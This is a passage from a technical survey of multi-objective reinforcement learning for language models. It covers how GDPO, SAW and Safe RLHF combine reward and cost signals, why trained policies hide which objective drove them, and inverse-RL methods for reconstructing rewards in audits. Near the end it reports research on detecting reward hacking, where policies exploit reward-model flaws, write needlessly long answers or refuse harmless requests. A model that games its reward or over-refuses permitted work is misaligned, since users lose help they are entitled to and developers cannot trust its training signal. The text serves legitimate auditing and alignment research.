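Jiang and colleagues' results with GDPO on mathematics contradict NVIDIA's. Both of their policies were less accurate after training than before, though at least 97% of their responses met the length limit. The policies may have learned to produce short responses instead of correct ones, which are harder to produce. In NVIDIA's runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, but correctness then recovered. NVIDIA started from models that could already reason or follow instructions, while Jiang and colleagues started from base models.

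Separate normalisation can't explain the failure on its own, because the version without the batch step did almost as well as GRPO. On tool use with the 7B model, the order is reversed, and the version without the batch step did far worse than GDPO. The table reports only one trained policy for each method and model, so some of these differences may come from unstable runs.

DVAO also raises doubts about the usual explanation for GDPO's gains, which NVIDIA attributes to a larger number of distinct advantage values. DVAO does not tell apart responses with equal totals, yet it had the highest accuracy of these methods in all four columns. Better control over the size of the update may matter more than making that distinction, although no experiment here varies one without the other.

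He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, start from the observation that a policy learns some objectives sooner than others. Once nearly all responses satisfy an objective, the remaining differences in its reward are mostly noise, but GDPO enlarges them to full size. In their four-response example, random variations of ±0.05 in one reward become ±1.41 after normalisation, almost as large as the ±1.73 from a real difference in the other, and the wrong response comes out on top. Their method, stage-aware dynamic weighting, sets each weight according to the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the whole batch:

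$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = n\,\frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \text{CV}_l}$$

A small constant prevents division by zero, and He and colleagues shift rewards that can be negative so that the mean is positive. The factor $n$, the number of rewards, keeps the weights at 1 on average.

The spread doesn't cancel as it does in DVAO, because it comes from the batch and is divided by the mean. If every group in the batch looked like the three-response example, the coefficients would be in the ratio 1 to 2 and the weights would be 2/3 and 4/3. The advantages would then be −0.38, −0.38 and +0.77, so the policy would learn to prefer the third response. The method breaks the tie in favour of the objective that the policy satisfies less often.

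That rule suits an objective such as correct formatting, but it could be a problem for safety. If a fraction $p$ of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. When 99% of responses are safe and 50% are helpful, safety gets a weight of 0.18 and helpfulness a weight of 1.82. The method treats the rare unsafe response largely as noise, although it may be the most important one in the batch. He and colleagues allow developers to multiply the weights by fixed priorities, but developers would have to anticipate the problem.

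On tool calling, the gains were small. These figures are overall accuracy, averaged over four evaluations:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

The four evaluations reduce the noise in measuring each policy but not the variation between training runs, and that variation could account for differences of this size. On the larger model, plain GDPO did worse than GRPO, so the advantage NVIDIA found over five runs doesn't hold in every setup.

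Calculations that use the whole batch also make training harder to reconstruct. With GRPO and fixed weights, a developer can recalculate every advantage in a group from the separate scores for that group's responses. The same works for DVAO, because its weights come from the same group. GDPO also rescales the advantages across the batch, so a developer with only one group's scores can work out the balance between the objectives but not the final size of the advantages. With SAW, even the balance depends on every response in the batch, so the developer couldn't recover it from one group's scores.

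## What the policy update keeps of the separate advantages

The policy update uses only the number that combines a token's reward and cost advantages. Many different pairs of advantages give the same number, so the update doesn't preserve how each objective affected the token. A developer who saved the scores and advantages can often work that out.

### One number per token

With λ = 1, *Safe RLHF* subtracts the cost advantage from the reward advantage and halves the result. Two very different tokens can then get the same push:

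| | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | +1.2 | +0.9 | (1.2 − 0.9)/2 = +0.15 |
| Token B | −0.2 | −0.5 | (−0.2 + 0.5)/2 = +0.15 |

Compared with the critics' predictions, token A makes the response more helpful and more harmful, while token B makes it less helpful and less harmful. Training reinforces token A for its helpfulness and token B for its safety. Any pair of advantages gives the same result if the reward advantage is 0.3 higher than the cost advantage.

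*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise gives each sampled response a single weight in the update, usually called the advantage. This weight multiplies a gradient that depends on the text and the current policy, not on the objectives. If the same token at the same point had token A's advantages in one run and token B's in another, the policy's parameters would change identically in both runs.

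The policy also receives only a number when a method never mixes the objectives within an update. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* describes one such method, CRPO, which uses only the reward advantage while the cost is within its limit and only the cost advantage when it is not. The program logs how many updates used each objective, but it does not pass that count to the policy.

### Why one critic can replace two

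Generalized advantage estimation adds up prediction errors with fixed weights, so it is linear in the rewards and the critics' predictions. Subtracting λ times the cost error from the reward error gives

$$\delta^r_t - \lambda \delta^c_t = (r_t - \lambda c_t) + \gamma\big(V^r - \lambda V^c\big)(s_{t+1}) - \big(V^r - \lambda V^c\big)(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the prediction error of a single critic that receives the reward $r - \lambda c$ and predicts $V^r - \lambda V^c$. Summing over later tokens with the same weights gives

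$$\hat A^{\,r-\lambda c}_t = \hat A^r_t - \lambda \hat A^c_t.$$

Separate reward and cost critics give the policy the same update at every token as a single critic trained on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, provided that λ is fixed, the critics are exact, and both objectives use the same γ and κ. An exact critic predicts an average, and the average of $r - \lambda c$ is the average of $r$ minus λ times the average of $c$, so the single critic would predict exactly $V^r - \lambda V^c$. Under these conditions, no one could tell from the policy which design the developer used.

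The single-critic version needs no special code. The advantage function in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, takes token rewards, critic values, a mask for the end of the response and the two constants. None of these inputs identifies the objectives, so a developer can pass $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.

### Where the two designs differ

Critic errors change what the policy learns, but the update does not identify the reason for the change. If the reward critic's prediction is too high by $e_r$ and the cost critic's by $e_c$, the combined prediction is too high by $e_r - \lambda e_c$, while a single critic may make a different error. If all the critics are linear layers on the same fixed features, fitted by least squares to the same responses, the single critic's predictions equal $V^r - \lambda V^c$, errors included. This equality is not guaranteed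 for large networks trained in small steps.

When λ changes, a single critic's prediction is too high by $(\lambda_{new} - \lambda_{old})V^c$ until the critic adjusts. Moving λ to 2 also separates the two tokens in the table, giving token A a combined advantage of −0.20 and token B one of +0.27, so training now suppresses A and reinforces B. Someone with saved checkpoints and the history of λ could look for behaviours that became more common as λ rose. The final model weights contain only the accumulated result. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusted the reward weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness during training and found that the weight on accuracy kept growing, so no single set of reward weights describes such a run.

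When each objective is clipped separately, the update depends on the separate advantages only after a token's probability has left the permitted range. The table shows the coefficient on the gradient after the probability has risen by more than 10% in a batch, the limit in *Safe RLHF*. Below that limit, the coefficient is +0.15 in every case.

| Method | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the advantages, then clip | 0 | 0 |
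| Clip each objective, with the cost term corrected | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Clip each objective, as in the equations of Dai and colleagues | 0 | +0.15 |

The two tokens can therefore end up with different probabilities. But each token still gets a single coefficient, and other pairs of reward and cost advantages would produce the same one.

Separate normalisation changes the weight on cost. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare both orders for GRPO with Lagrange multipliers. If the developer combines the scores first, the common standard deviation in the denominator changes the size of the whole update for that group but leaves the balance between reward and cost at λ. If the developer normalises each score first, the effective weight on cost, in the original units, is

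$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\, \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C},$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of reward and cost in the group. For the question about the neighbour's door, reward differs by 3 between the two answers and cost by 5, so a nominal λ of 1 becomes 0.6. That is the value at which the two answers tie, which is why GDPO's advantages cancelled.

Girgis and colleagues nevertheless prefer to normalise the scores before combining them, because when the scores are combined first, raising one multiplier changes the common denominator and therefore the strength of every other objective. They found that normalising first kept policies closer to their limits without reducing performance in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. They acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

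Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even with only one reward. When answers are either right or wrong, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* shows that GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, instead of $p$ itself. The slope of this function is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 5 at $p = 0.99$, so prompts that the policy nearly always answers correctly get extra weight. Either kind of normalisation changes what the policy learns without leaving a record of the change.

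Value heads that share the policy's network are an exception, because training corrects each head's prediction errors separately. With κ = 1, the two heads' predictions were too low by 1.2 and 0.9 for token A, and too high by 0.2 and 0.5 for token B. The gradients of these errors flow into the shared layers, so the policy's weights receive separate information about reward and cost. The network could then develop features that predict harm in particular, though a refusal might not depend on them. *Safe RLHF* keeps its critics in separate networks, so this cannot happen there.

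Objectives can also act on different prompts. If every response to an algebra question has a cost of −4, the cost advantage is zero and helpfulness supplies the whole reward signal on that prompt. An investigator with the reward and cost models could find such prompts and attribute their direct effect to helpfulness. This nearly labels the update by objective, but the evidence comes from the prompts and the scoring models. All prompts also train the same weights, so updates from burglary questions can change how the policy answers a locksmith. On the burglary questions, both scores vary, so it remains unclear which objective produced the update.

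### The optimum under a KL penalty

These arguments apply to single updates. The objectives might still be recoverable from a policy after thousands of updates. The KL penalty allows an exact check of this for a policy that has reached its optimum.

For one prompt, the policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

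subject to its probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

$$R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta - \mu(x) = 0,$$

where $\mu(x)$ enforces the sum. Everything that doesn't depend on the response goes into one constant per prompt:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

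$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. The log-ratio of a response is therefore $(R - \lambda C)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, where $\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Reward and cost appear only in the combination $R - \lambda C$. In *Safe RLHF*, which splits the KL penalty and divides by $1+\lambda$, this combination is scaled by $2/(\beta(1+\lambda))$ instead of $1/\beta$.

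The cost limit determines λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the optimal policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, and that when the limit binds, the right λ makes the average cost equal the limit. In the door example with a limit of zero, the policy must refuse 60% of the time. If the reference model refuses half the time and β = 1, then log(0.6/0.4) = 5λ − 3, so λ is about 0.68, compared with 0.6 without a KL penalty.

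Once λ has its optimal value, the cost limit is no longer needed. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) therefore replaces constrained training with two steps, first calculating λ and then doing ordinary training on the combined score. A policy trained under a cost limit can thus have the same optimum as one trained on a fixed mixture of the scores.

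The order of training also has no effect on the final policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains first for reward and then for safety, using the first stage's policy as the reference for the second. The stages multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ and $e^{-\lambda C/\beta}$, and multiplication gives the same result in either order. This argument depends on the form of the KL penalty and fails for other measures of distance.

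A history of changing weights can vanish in the same way. Suppose a developer runs *Safe RLHF* twice with the same reward and cost models, once with λ = 0.5 and again with λ = 2, starting the second run from the policy produced by the first and using that policy as the reference. If both runs reach their optimum, the total log-ratio is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{R - 0.5C}{1.5} + \frac{R - 2C}{3}\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}(R - C).$$

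At the optimum, two runs with λ = 1 give exactly the same policy. Actual training stops short of the optimum, so the order or history may still have some effect, but nothing in the objective preserves that effect.

### Different rewards and costs, the same policy

The formula also shows how much freedom remains in explaining a policy. Take any function $f(x,y)$, add $f$ to the reward and add $f/\lambda$ to the cost:

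$$(R + f) - \lambda\left(C + \frac{f}{\lambda}\right) = R - \lambda C$$

The combined score is unchanged, so the optimal policy is too. The two runs compared at the start, one with a cost model and one without, are an example with λ = 1:

| | Full answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward and cost | 2 and 3 | −1 and −2 |
| $f$ | −3 | +2 |
| New reward and cost | −1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The new cost is zero for both answers, so the whole preference for refusing comes from the helpfulness reward. Even unlimited samples from the policy cannot rule out either version. This assumes λ stays fixed. If training adjusts λ to meet a cost limit, that limit has to shift by the average of $f/\lambda$ under the policy.

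Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has studied related ambiguities. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example in which an agent that is also rewarded for randomness chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. The agent would choose the better action 88% of the time without a constraint, but the constraint limits this to 75%. The rate would still be 75% if the better action were worth 3 or 10, because the multiplier would rise to compensate. An observer who ignored the constraint would infer that the action was worth only log 3 ≈ 1.1.

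In the door example, too, the policy refuses 60% of the time whether annotators prefer the full answer by 3 points or by 30, although λ is about 6.1 in the second case. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out, a reward inferred while ignoring the constraint may predict the wrong behaviour once the constraint changes. So $R - \lambda C$ alone is not enough to predict what the policy would have become under a looser limit on harm.

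Rewards for individual tokens are even harder to recover. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that behaviour determines a reward only up to an arbitrary value function. For a language model, we can choose any function $\eta$ of the text so far that is 0 at the end of a response, and add $\eta(s_{t+1}) - \eta(s_t)$ to every token's reward. Over a whole response these additions sum to $-\eta(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$, so the optimal policy doesn't change and we can't tell from it which token earned the reward.

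That paper also shows that observing two agents in different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity. Two policies trained with the same reward, cost and reference models but different values of λ would help similarly here. A policy trained with λ = 0 gives the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, and comparing it with a policy trained with both scores gives the cost. To separate the objectives this way, a developer must train and keep a second policy.

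Human comparisons also provide information about objectives. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), each response already has a known score on every objective, and the method estimates the weights behind people's choices. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to one over the square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) attempts the harder task of inferring the objectives themselves, using comparisons with four possible outcomes. Its guarantees weaken as objectives are added, and it guarantees nothing for more than three. Even a good result may not show which objective is which, so the names "helpfulness" and "harm" would have to come from another source.

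### Recovering λ when both scores are known

The ambiguity shrinks if an investigator has the reward and cost models from training. Their scores fix $R$ and $C$, so nobody is free to add $f$. What remains unknown is the weight on each score:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = a\,R(x,y) - b\,C(x,y) + \text{constant}(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward and cost of zero, and the investigator measures two others relative to it:

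| Reward | Cost | Log-ratio, relative to the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

The last two rows give $2a - b = 0$ and $a + b = 3$, so $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$. If the simple formula for the optimum applies, $\beta = 1$. The *Safe RLHF* version gives the same $\lambda$ but $\beta = 2/3$, because in that version $a + b = 2/\beta$.

With many responses, an investigator would subtract each prompt's average from the log-ratios and both scores, then fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares. The scores must not be *collinear*, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other after this subtraction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result, that the reward can be recovered exactly if it is a weighted sum of known features and those features don't overlap with the costs or with changes that leave behaviour the same.

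Two kinds of response to one prompt are not enough to determine both $a$ and λ. If the policy's refusals rise from 50% to 80% in the door example, the investigator has only one equation, $5b - 3a = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. Both $a = 1$ with λ ≈ 0.88 and $a = 2$ with λ ≈ 0.74 satisfy it. The investigator also needs responses that mix the qualities differently, such as partial instructions or a refusal that suggests calling a locksmith.

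A perfect fit still wouldn't prove that training used a cost model. For the policy trained only on helpfulness judgements that penalised burglary instructions, the combined score on this prompt equals the original $R - C$. If the same held for every other prompt, a regression on the original scores would give λ = 1 for a policy that never had a cost signal. The regression's estimate of λ assumes that training used both scores, which only a training record can confirm.

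### What breaks the regression in practice

Correlated scores make the estimates unstable. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so using both in one regression would make the standard error of each coefficient about 2.9 times as large as with uncorrelated scores. λ is a ratio of two such coefficients and can be even less certain.

The formula also requires a policy close to its optimum, and a weak KL penalty makes that hard to verify. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use the identity

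$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

averaged over prompts, where $J$ is the average score minus the KL penalty. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best value is only 0.1 away from the optimum in KL divergence if β is 0.1, but 10 away if β is 0.001. Training can look finished while the log-ratios are still far from the formula. In training without a KL penalty, the formula doesn't apply at all.

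Other parts of training add distortions. *Safe RLHF* changes λ throughout training and adds a supervised loss, which raises the log-ratios of responses that resemble the supervised examples, regardless of their reward or cost. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own scale, and normalising the reward and cost scores separately also gives each prompt its own λ. For RePO, the regression should use $\max(C, 0)$ instead of $C$, because RePO penalises only costs above zero.

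The log-ratio has to cover the whole response, because at the optimum a token's log-ratio depends on an average of $e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}$ over all possible continuations, and this average doesn't split into a reward part and a cost part. Regressing token by token on the advantages would therefore be wrong even for a perfectly trained policy. A small sample may also miss the behaviour that changed most, for example if the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model in one response out of a thousand.

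### The closest experiment

Hamidieh and colleagues ran a similar regression in the opposite direction. They trained separate copies of a small language model on different rewards and measured the copies' log-ratios on a shared set of responses. They then fitted a weighted sum of those log-ratios to a new reward's scores, and combined the copies with those weights to predict the policy that training on the new reward would produce.

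One set of experiments used ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety scores. The researchers trained one policy on each score with PPO and a KL penalty, and three more on mixtures of the two, with weights of 50:50, 75:25 and 25:75. For each mixture, the additive formula's prediction was closer to the jointly trained policy than the reference model was. The median distance was 58% of the reference model's, so the formula captured some, but far from all, of the effect of joint training.

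Their tests also show why an investigator should subtract each prompt's average. The table compares weights fitted on small samples with weights fitted on the full set of 323 prompts. The weights combine 20 simple text measures, such as sentence length. A cosine of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions.

| Sample | Policies trained with DPO | Policies trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
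| 100 prompts, four responses each, averages subtracted | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25 prompts, four responses each, averages subtracted | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 320 prompts, one response each, averages not subtracted | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Policies differed less than the rewards that produced them. Among the 20 policies trained with GRPO, the log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. In another set of ten policies, each trained on a different reward model, the log-ratios of nine policies explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, whereas nine of the rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth. Two objectives can therefore give clearly different scores and still change a policy in similar ways, which makes it harder to tell from the policy's behaviour which objective was responsible.

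The changes to the weights, by contrast, were nearly orthogonal. An investigator would need to compare runs on the same reward with different random seeds before concluding that the direction of the change identifies an objective better than behaviour does, because those runs could also produce nearly orthogonal changes.

None of these experiments includes a regression of a jointly trained policy's log-ratios on the reward and cost to recover λ. The three ArmoRM mixtures would be a good test because their weights are known. After accounting for any rescaling of the scores, the estimated ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight should be 1, 1/3 and 3.

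## Reconstructing the reward from the trained model's behaviour

The regression in the previous section requires the reward and cost models from training, which outsiders seldom have. Often they can only collect responses from the model before and after training. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from those responses alone. For a fine-tuned language model, this means finding a score that is higher for responses that became more common after training. If the model refused the question about the neighbour's door 50% of the time before training and 80% after, the refusal should score higher than the full answer.

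The same technique can train language models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) used it to learn from example texts. The resulting models matched or beat those trained by ordinary imitation, and their outputs were more varied. An audit, however, aims to recover the reward the developers used, and a reconstructed reward that produces a good model may still differ from it.

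### Fitting a reward to toxic and non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each with PPO on a single reward, the negative of a classifier's toxicity score, and then tried to reconstruct that reward with a *maximum-margin* method. The method freezes the original language model, takes its internal state $h(y)$ for a text $y$, and fits a linear score $\hat R(y) = w^\top h(y) + b$. Each training pair has a text $y^+$ that represents the trained policy and a text $y^-$ that represents the original. With $z = \hat R(y^+) - \hat R(y^-)$, the loss is

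$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \begin{cases} -z & \text{if } z > 0 \\ -2z & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

so pairs in the wrong order count double. This loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so it doesn't fix their scale.

The main result is that the reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The error analysis in the paper's appendix gives lower figures, on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic test sentences:

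| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences recognised | 50% | 95.2% |
| Non-toxic sentences accepted | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy implied by these rates | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The two sets of figures may come from different runs or thresholds. Neither directly measures how well the method recovers a training reward from a policy. The training pairs in these runs were human-written comments with toxicity labels, which stood in for the outputs of an ideally trained policy, and the accuracy figures compare the reconstruction with human labels. The larger model's reconstruction agreed with the classifier that had supplied the reward on only 72.0% of test sentences. In 14.6% of cases the reconstruction was right where the classifier was wrong, which is good for detecting toxicity but is an error in reconstructing the classifier.

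In other runs, PPO had hardly changed how toxic the outputs were, and the reconstruction failed. The 70M version classified every sentence as non-toxic, and the 410M version correctly identified 18.4% of the toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect ineffective training. But behaviour can also stay the same because strong signals cancel each other, as the relevance reward and the signals opposing it nearly did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

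Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. The share of toxic continuations from the 70M model fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% under the original reward. For the 410M model, it fell from 23.65% to 22.29%, compared with 22.16% under the original reward. The close match for the 410M model is weak evidence, because the original reward also reduced toxicity only slightly.

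### Rewards that fit equally well

Joselowitz and colleagues fitted for 60 epochs and obtained 60 different reward models. Eight of them classified about equally well but scored the sentences differently. Some gave large positive scores to non-toxic text, and others gave large negative scores to toxic text. The researchers call this variety a strength because each model is a plausible interpretation of the hidden reward, and a practitioner can choose among them or average them.

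The variety of rewards that fit the model's behaviour is a limitation for an audit. Some differences between these rewards also have no effect on behaviour. A reward of 1.4 for refusing and 0 for answering leads to the same policy as 0 for refusing and −1.4 for answering, and an accurate critic gives the same advantages in both cases. A reconstruction can therefore show that training favoured refusals over full answers, but not whether the developers rewarded refusals or penalised answers. The 60 models are also successive stages of a fitting process, so their spread doesn't measure how many rewards would fit.

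### Picking out the trained policy's response

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, published a more ambitious method in February 2026. It needs only sampled responses from the two models. For each prompt, they take one response $y^+$ from the trained policy and $K$ responses $y_j^-$ from the original model, and train a new network to pick out the first:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat R(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat R(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

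Bayes' theorem explains why this *contrastive loss* produces a reward. If candidate $i$ came from the trained policy and the others from the original, the probability of drawing the whole set is

$$\pi(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j \ne i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \prod_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x).$$

The last product is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare them. The probability that candidate $i$ is the right one therefore depends only on the ratios of policy to reference probability. The network performs best when $\hat R$ equals the log-ratio plus a constant that can differ between prompts. For a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty, the log-ratio equals the total training reward divided by β, again up to a constant for each prompt.

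In the door example, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the refusal and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the full answer. If each policy produced one of these two responses, there is an 80% chance that the refusal came from the trained policy. The network learns to score the refusal log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the full answer.

An investigator who can read the models' probabilities can calculate the log-ratio without training a network. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this log-ratio, the difference between two models' log-probabilities, as a reward and finds that very rare tokens distort the results. It therefore multiplies each token's log-ratio by the average of its two probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, its log-ratio is 4.6, but its weighted value is only about 0.0002. For "Sorry", which rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the weighted value is 0.31.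 Training a network on samples has the opposite weakness, because the network can't learn about rare behaviour that never appears in them.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they trained separately on each of five known reward models. They used 50,000 contrastive pairs, four responses from the original model for each one from the trained model, and a reward network with 98 million parameters. More pairs or a larger network brought almost no further gain.

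| Reward model used in training | Rank correlation with reconstruction | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.89 is the highest of the five, although the introduction says all five reached it. ArmoRM had the lowest. Its 19 attributes offered a good opportunity to look for separate objectives, but Beigi and colleagues compared the reconstruction only with ArmoRM's total.

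A reconstruction can also correlate highly with the total while missing an entire objective. If one objective contributed a fifth of the variance in the total, independently of the rest, a reconstruction that omitted only that objective would still have a correlation of about 0.89. A cost signal that matters on only a few prompts could easily be that small.

When Beigi and colleagues trained a new policy on a reconstructed reward, it scored 4.41 on the true reward, close to the original policy's 4.55 and far above the starting model's 2.15. GPT-4 preferred its responses 48.1% of the time. Despite earning a similar reward, the new policy still responded differently from the original. Its KL divergence from the original policy was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the starting model, so by this measure it had closed only about half the gap.

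### Dividing the reconstructed reward into features

The reconstructed reward is a neural network, so its score needs an explanation too. Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The autoencoder can use only a few features for any one text, a limit that is meant to give each feature a recognisable meaning.

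They apply it to the state $h$ just before the reward network's last layer. If $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, then $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$ plus a constant. The last layer is linear, with weights $w$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\hat R(x,y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + \text{constant}, \qquad \omega_i = w^\top d_i$$

The autoencoder's training loss penalises errors in $h$, with an extra penalty for errors that would change the score. The resulting scorecard lists how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from a response's reward. Removing a feature at this layer changes the score by exactly the listed amount. Nadaf found that contributions are a poor guide to importance for components in earlier layers, so that finding matters more for explaining what activates a feature.

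The next step looks for *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in a reward model to score well without responding better. It requires about 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled as hacked. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate its average contribution $\bar H_i$ on these examples and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contributions in general:

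$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The test flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but averages 0.6 on hacked examples has an index of 2.5 and is flagged. The threshold is strict because $\sigma_i$ measures the spread of single responses, while $\bar H_i$ is an average over many, so the test can miss features that add a little to every hacked response.

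Beigi and colleagues tested three settings. In the first, a policy raised an imperfect reward while a separate "gold" reward lagged behind. In the second, the policy wrote longer answers without improving them, and in the third it refused harmless requests. They added up the flagged features' contributions and used the size of the sum to detect hacked responses.

| Setting | Chance that a hacked response outranks a clean one | Average precision |
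|---|---|---|
| Imperfect reward | 91% | 0.84 |
| Excessive length | 88% | 0.81 |
| Over-cautious refusal | 86% | 0.78 |

The abstract says the method identifies hacking features with more than 90% precision, and the introduction makes the same claim about hacked outputs. These results don't support such a general claim. A strict enough threshold might reach 90% precision, but it would miss many hacked responses.

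In the refusal setting, the method flagged 19 features. GPT-4o sorted them into refusal templates, hedging and deference, and phrases that invoke safety. GPT-4o's input contained only passages from the hacked examples, so a "refusal template" feature may respond just as strongly to justified refusals.

The best evidence that the flagged features matter is that when Beigi and colleagues retrained the policy with a penalty on them, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The features are clearly related to excessive refusals, but this doesn't show which objective produced those refusals. The cause could be a cost model that reacts to the word "lockpick", or helpfulness annotators who dislike any advice about locks.

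### Measuring how much remains uncertain

A single reconstructed reward gives no indication of how many others would fit. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They use a linear reward $\theta^\top \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a frozen summary of the text, and start by treating every weight in θ as normally distributed around zero. Each pair of responses then updates the distribution through the Bradley–Terry formula:

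$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)]\big)$$

Here α is a fixed scale. With α = 1, this is the contrastive method with one original response per trained response. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

For Llama-3.2-1B trained to avoid toxicity, accuracy on pairs was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after all five. The log-determinant of the covariance, which measures the volume of plausible rewards, fell from −196 to −897. This reduction is spread over many weights. With one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's internal state, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%. Dividing the data into rounds can't be the source of the gain, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive in portions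 or all at once.

The approximation also leaves out the uncertainty that matters most for separating objectives, because Bou and colleagues give each weight its own normal distribution and ignore correlations between weights. Suppose two features had a correlation of 0.94, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. The data would determine the sum of their weights much more precisely than how that sum is split between them, but the approximation would give each weight only about a third of its true standard deviation.

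Their retraining test shows why accuracy on pairs isn't enough. When they ran PPO on the reward from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. The estimated variance also helped detect outputs from prompts that the researchers had marked with irrelevant keywords. It ranked outputs from marked prompts above outputs from clean ones 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity classifier.

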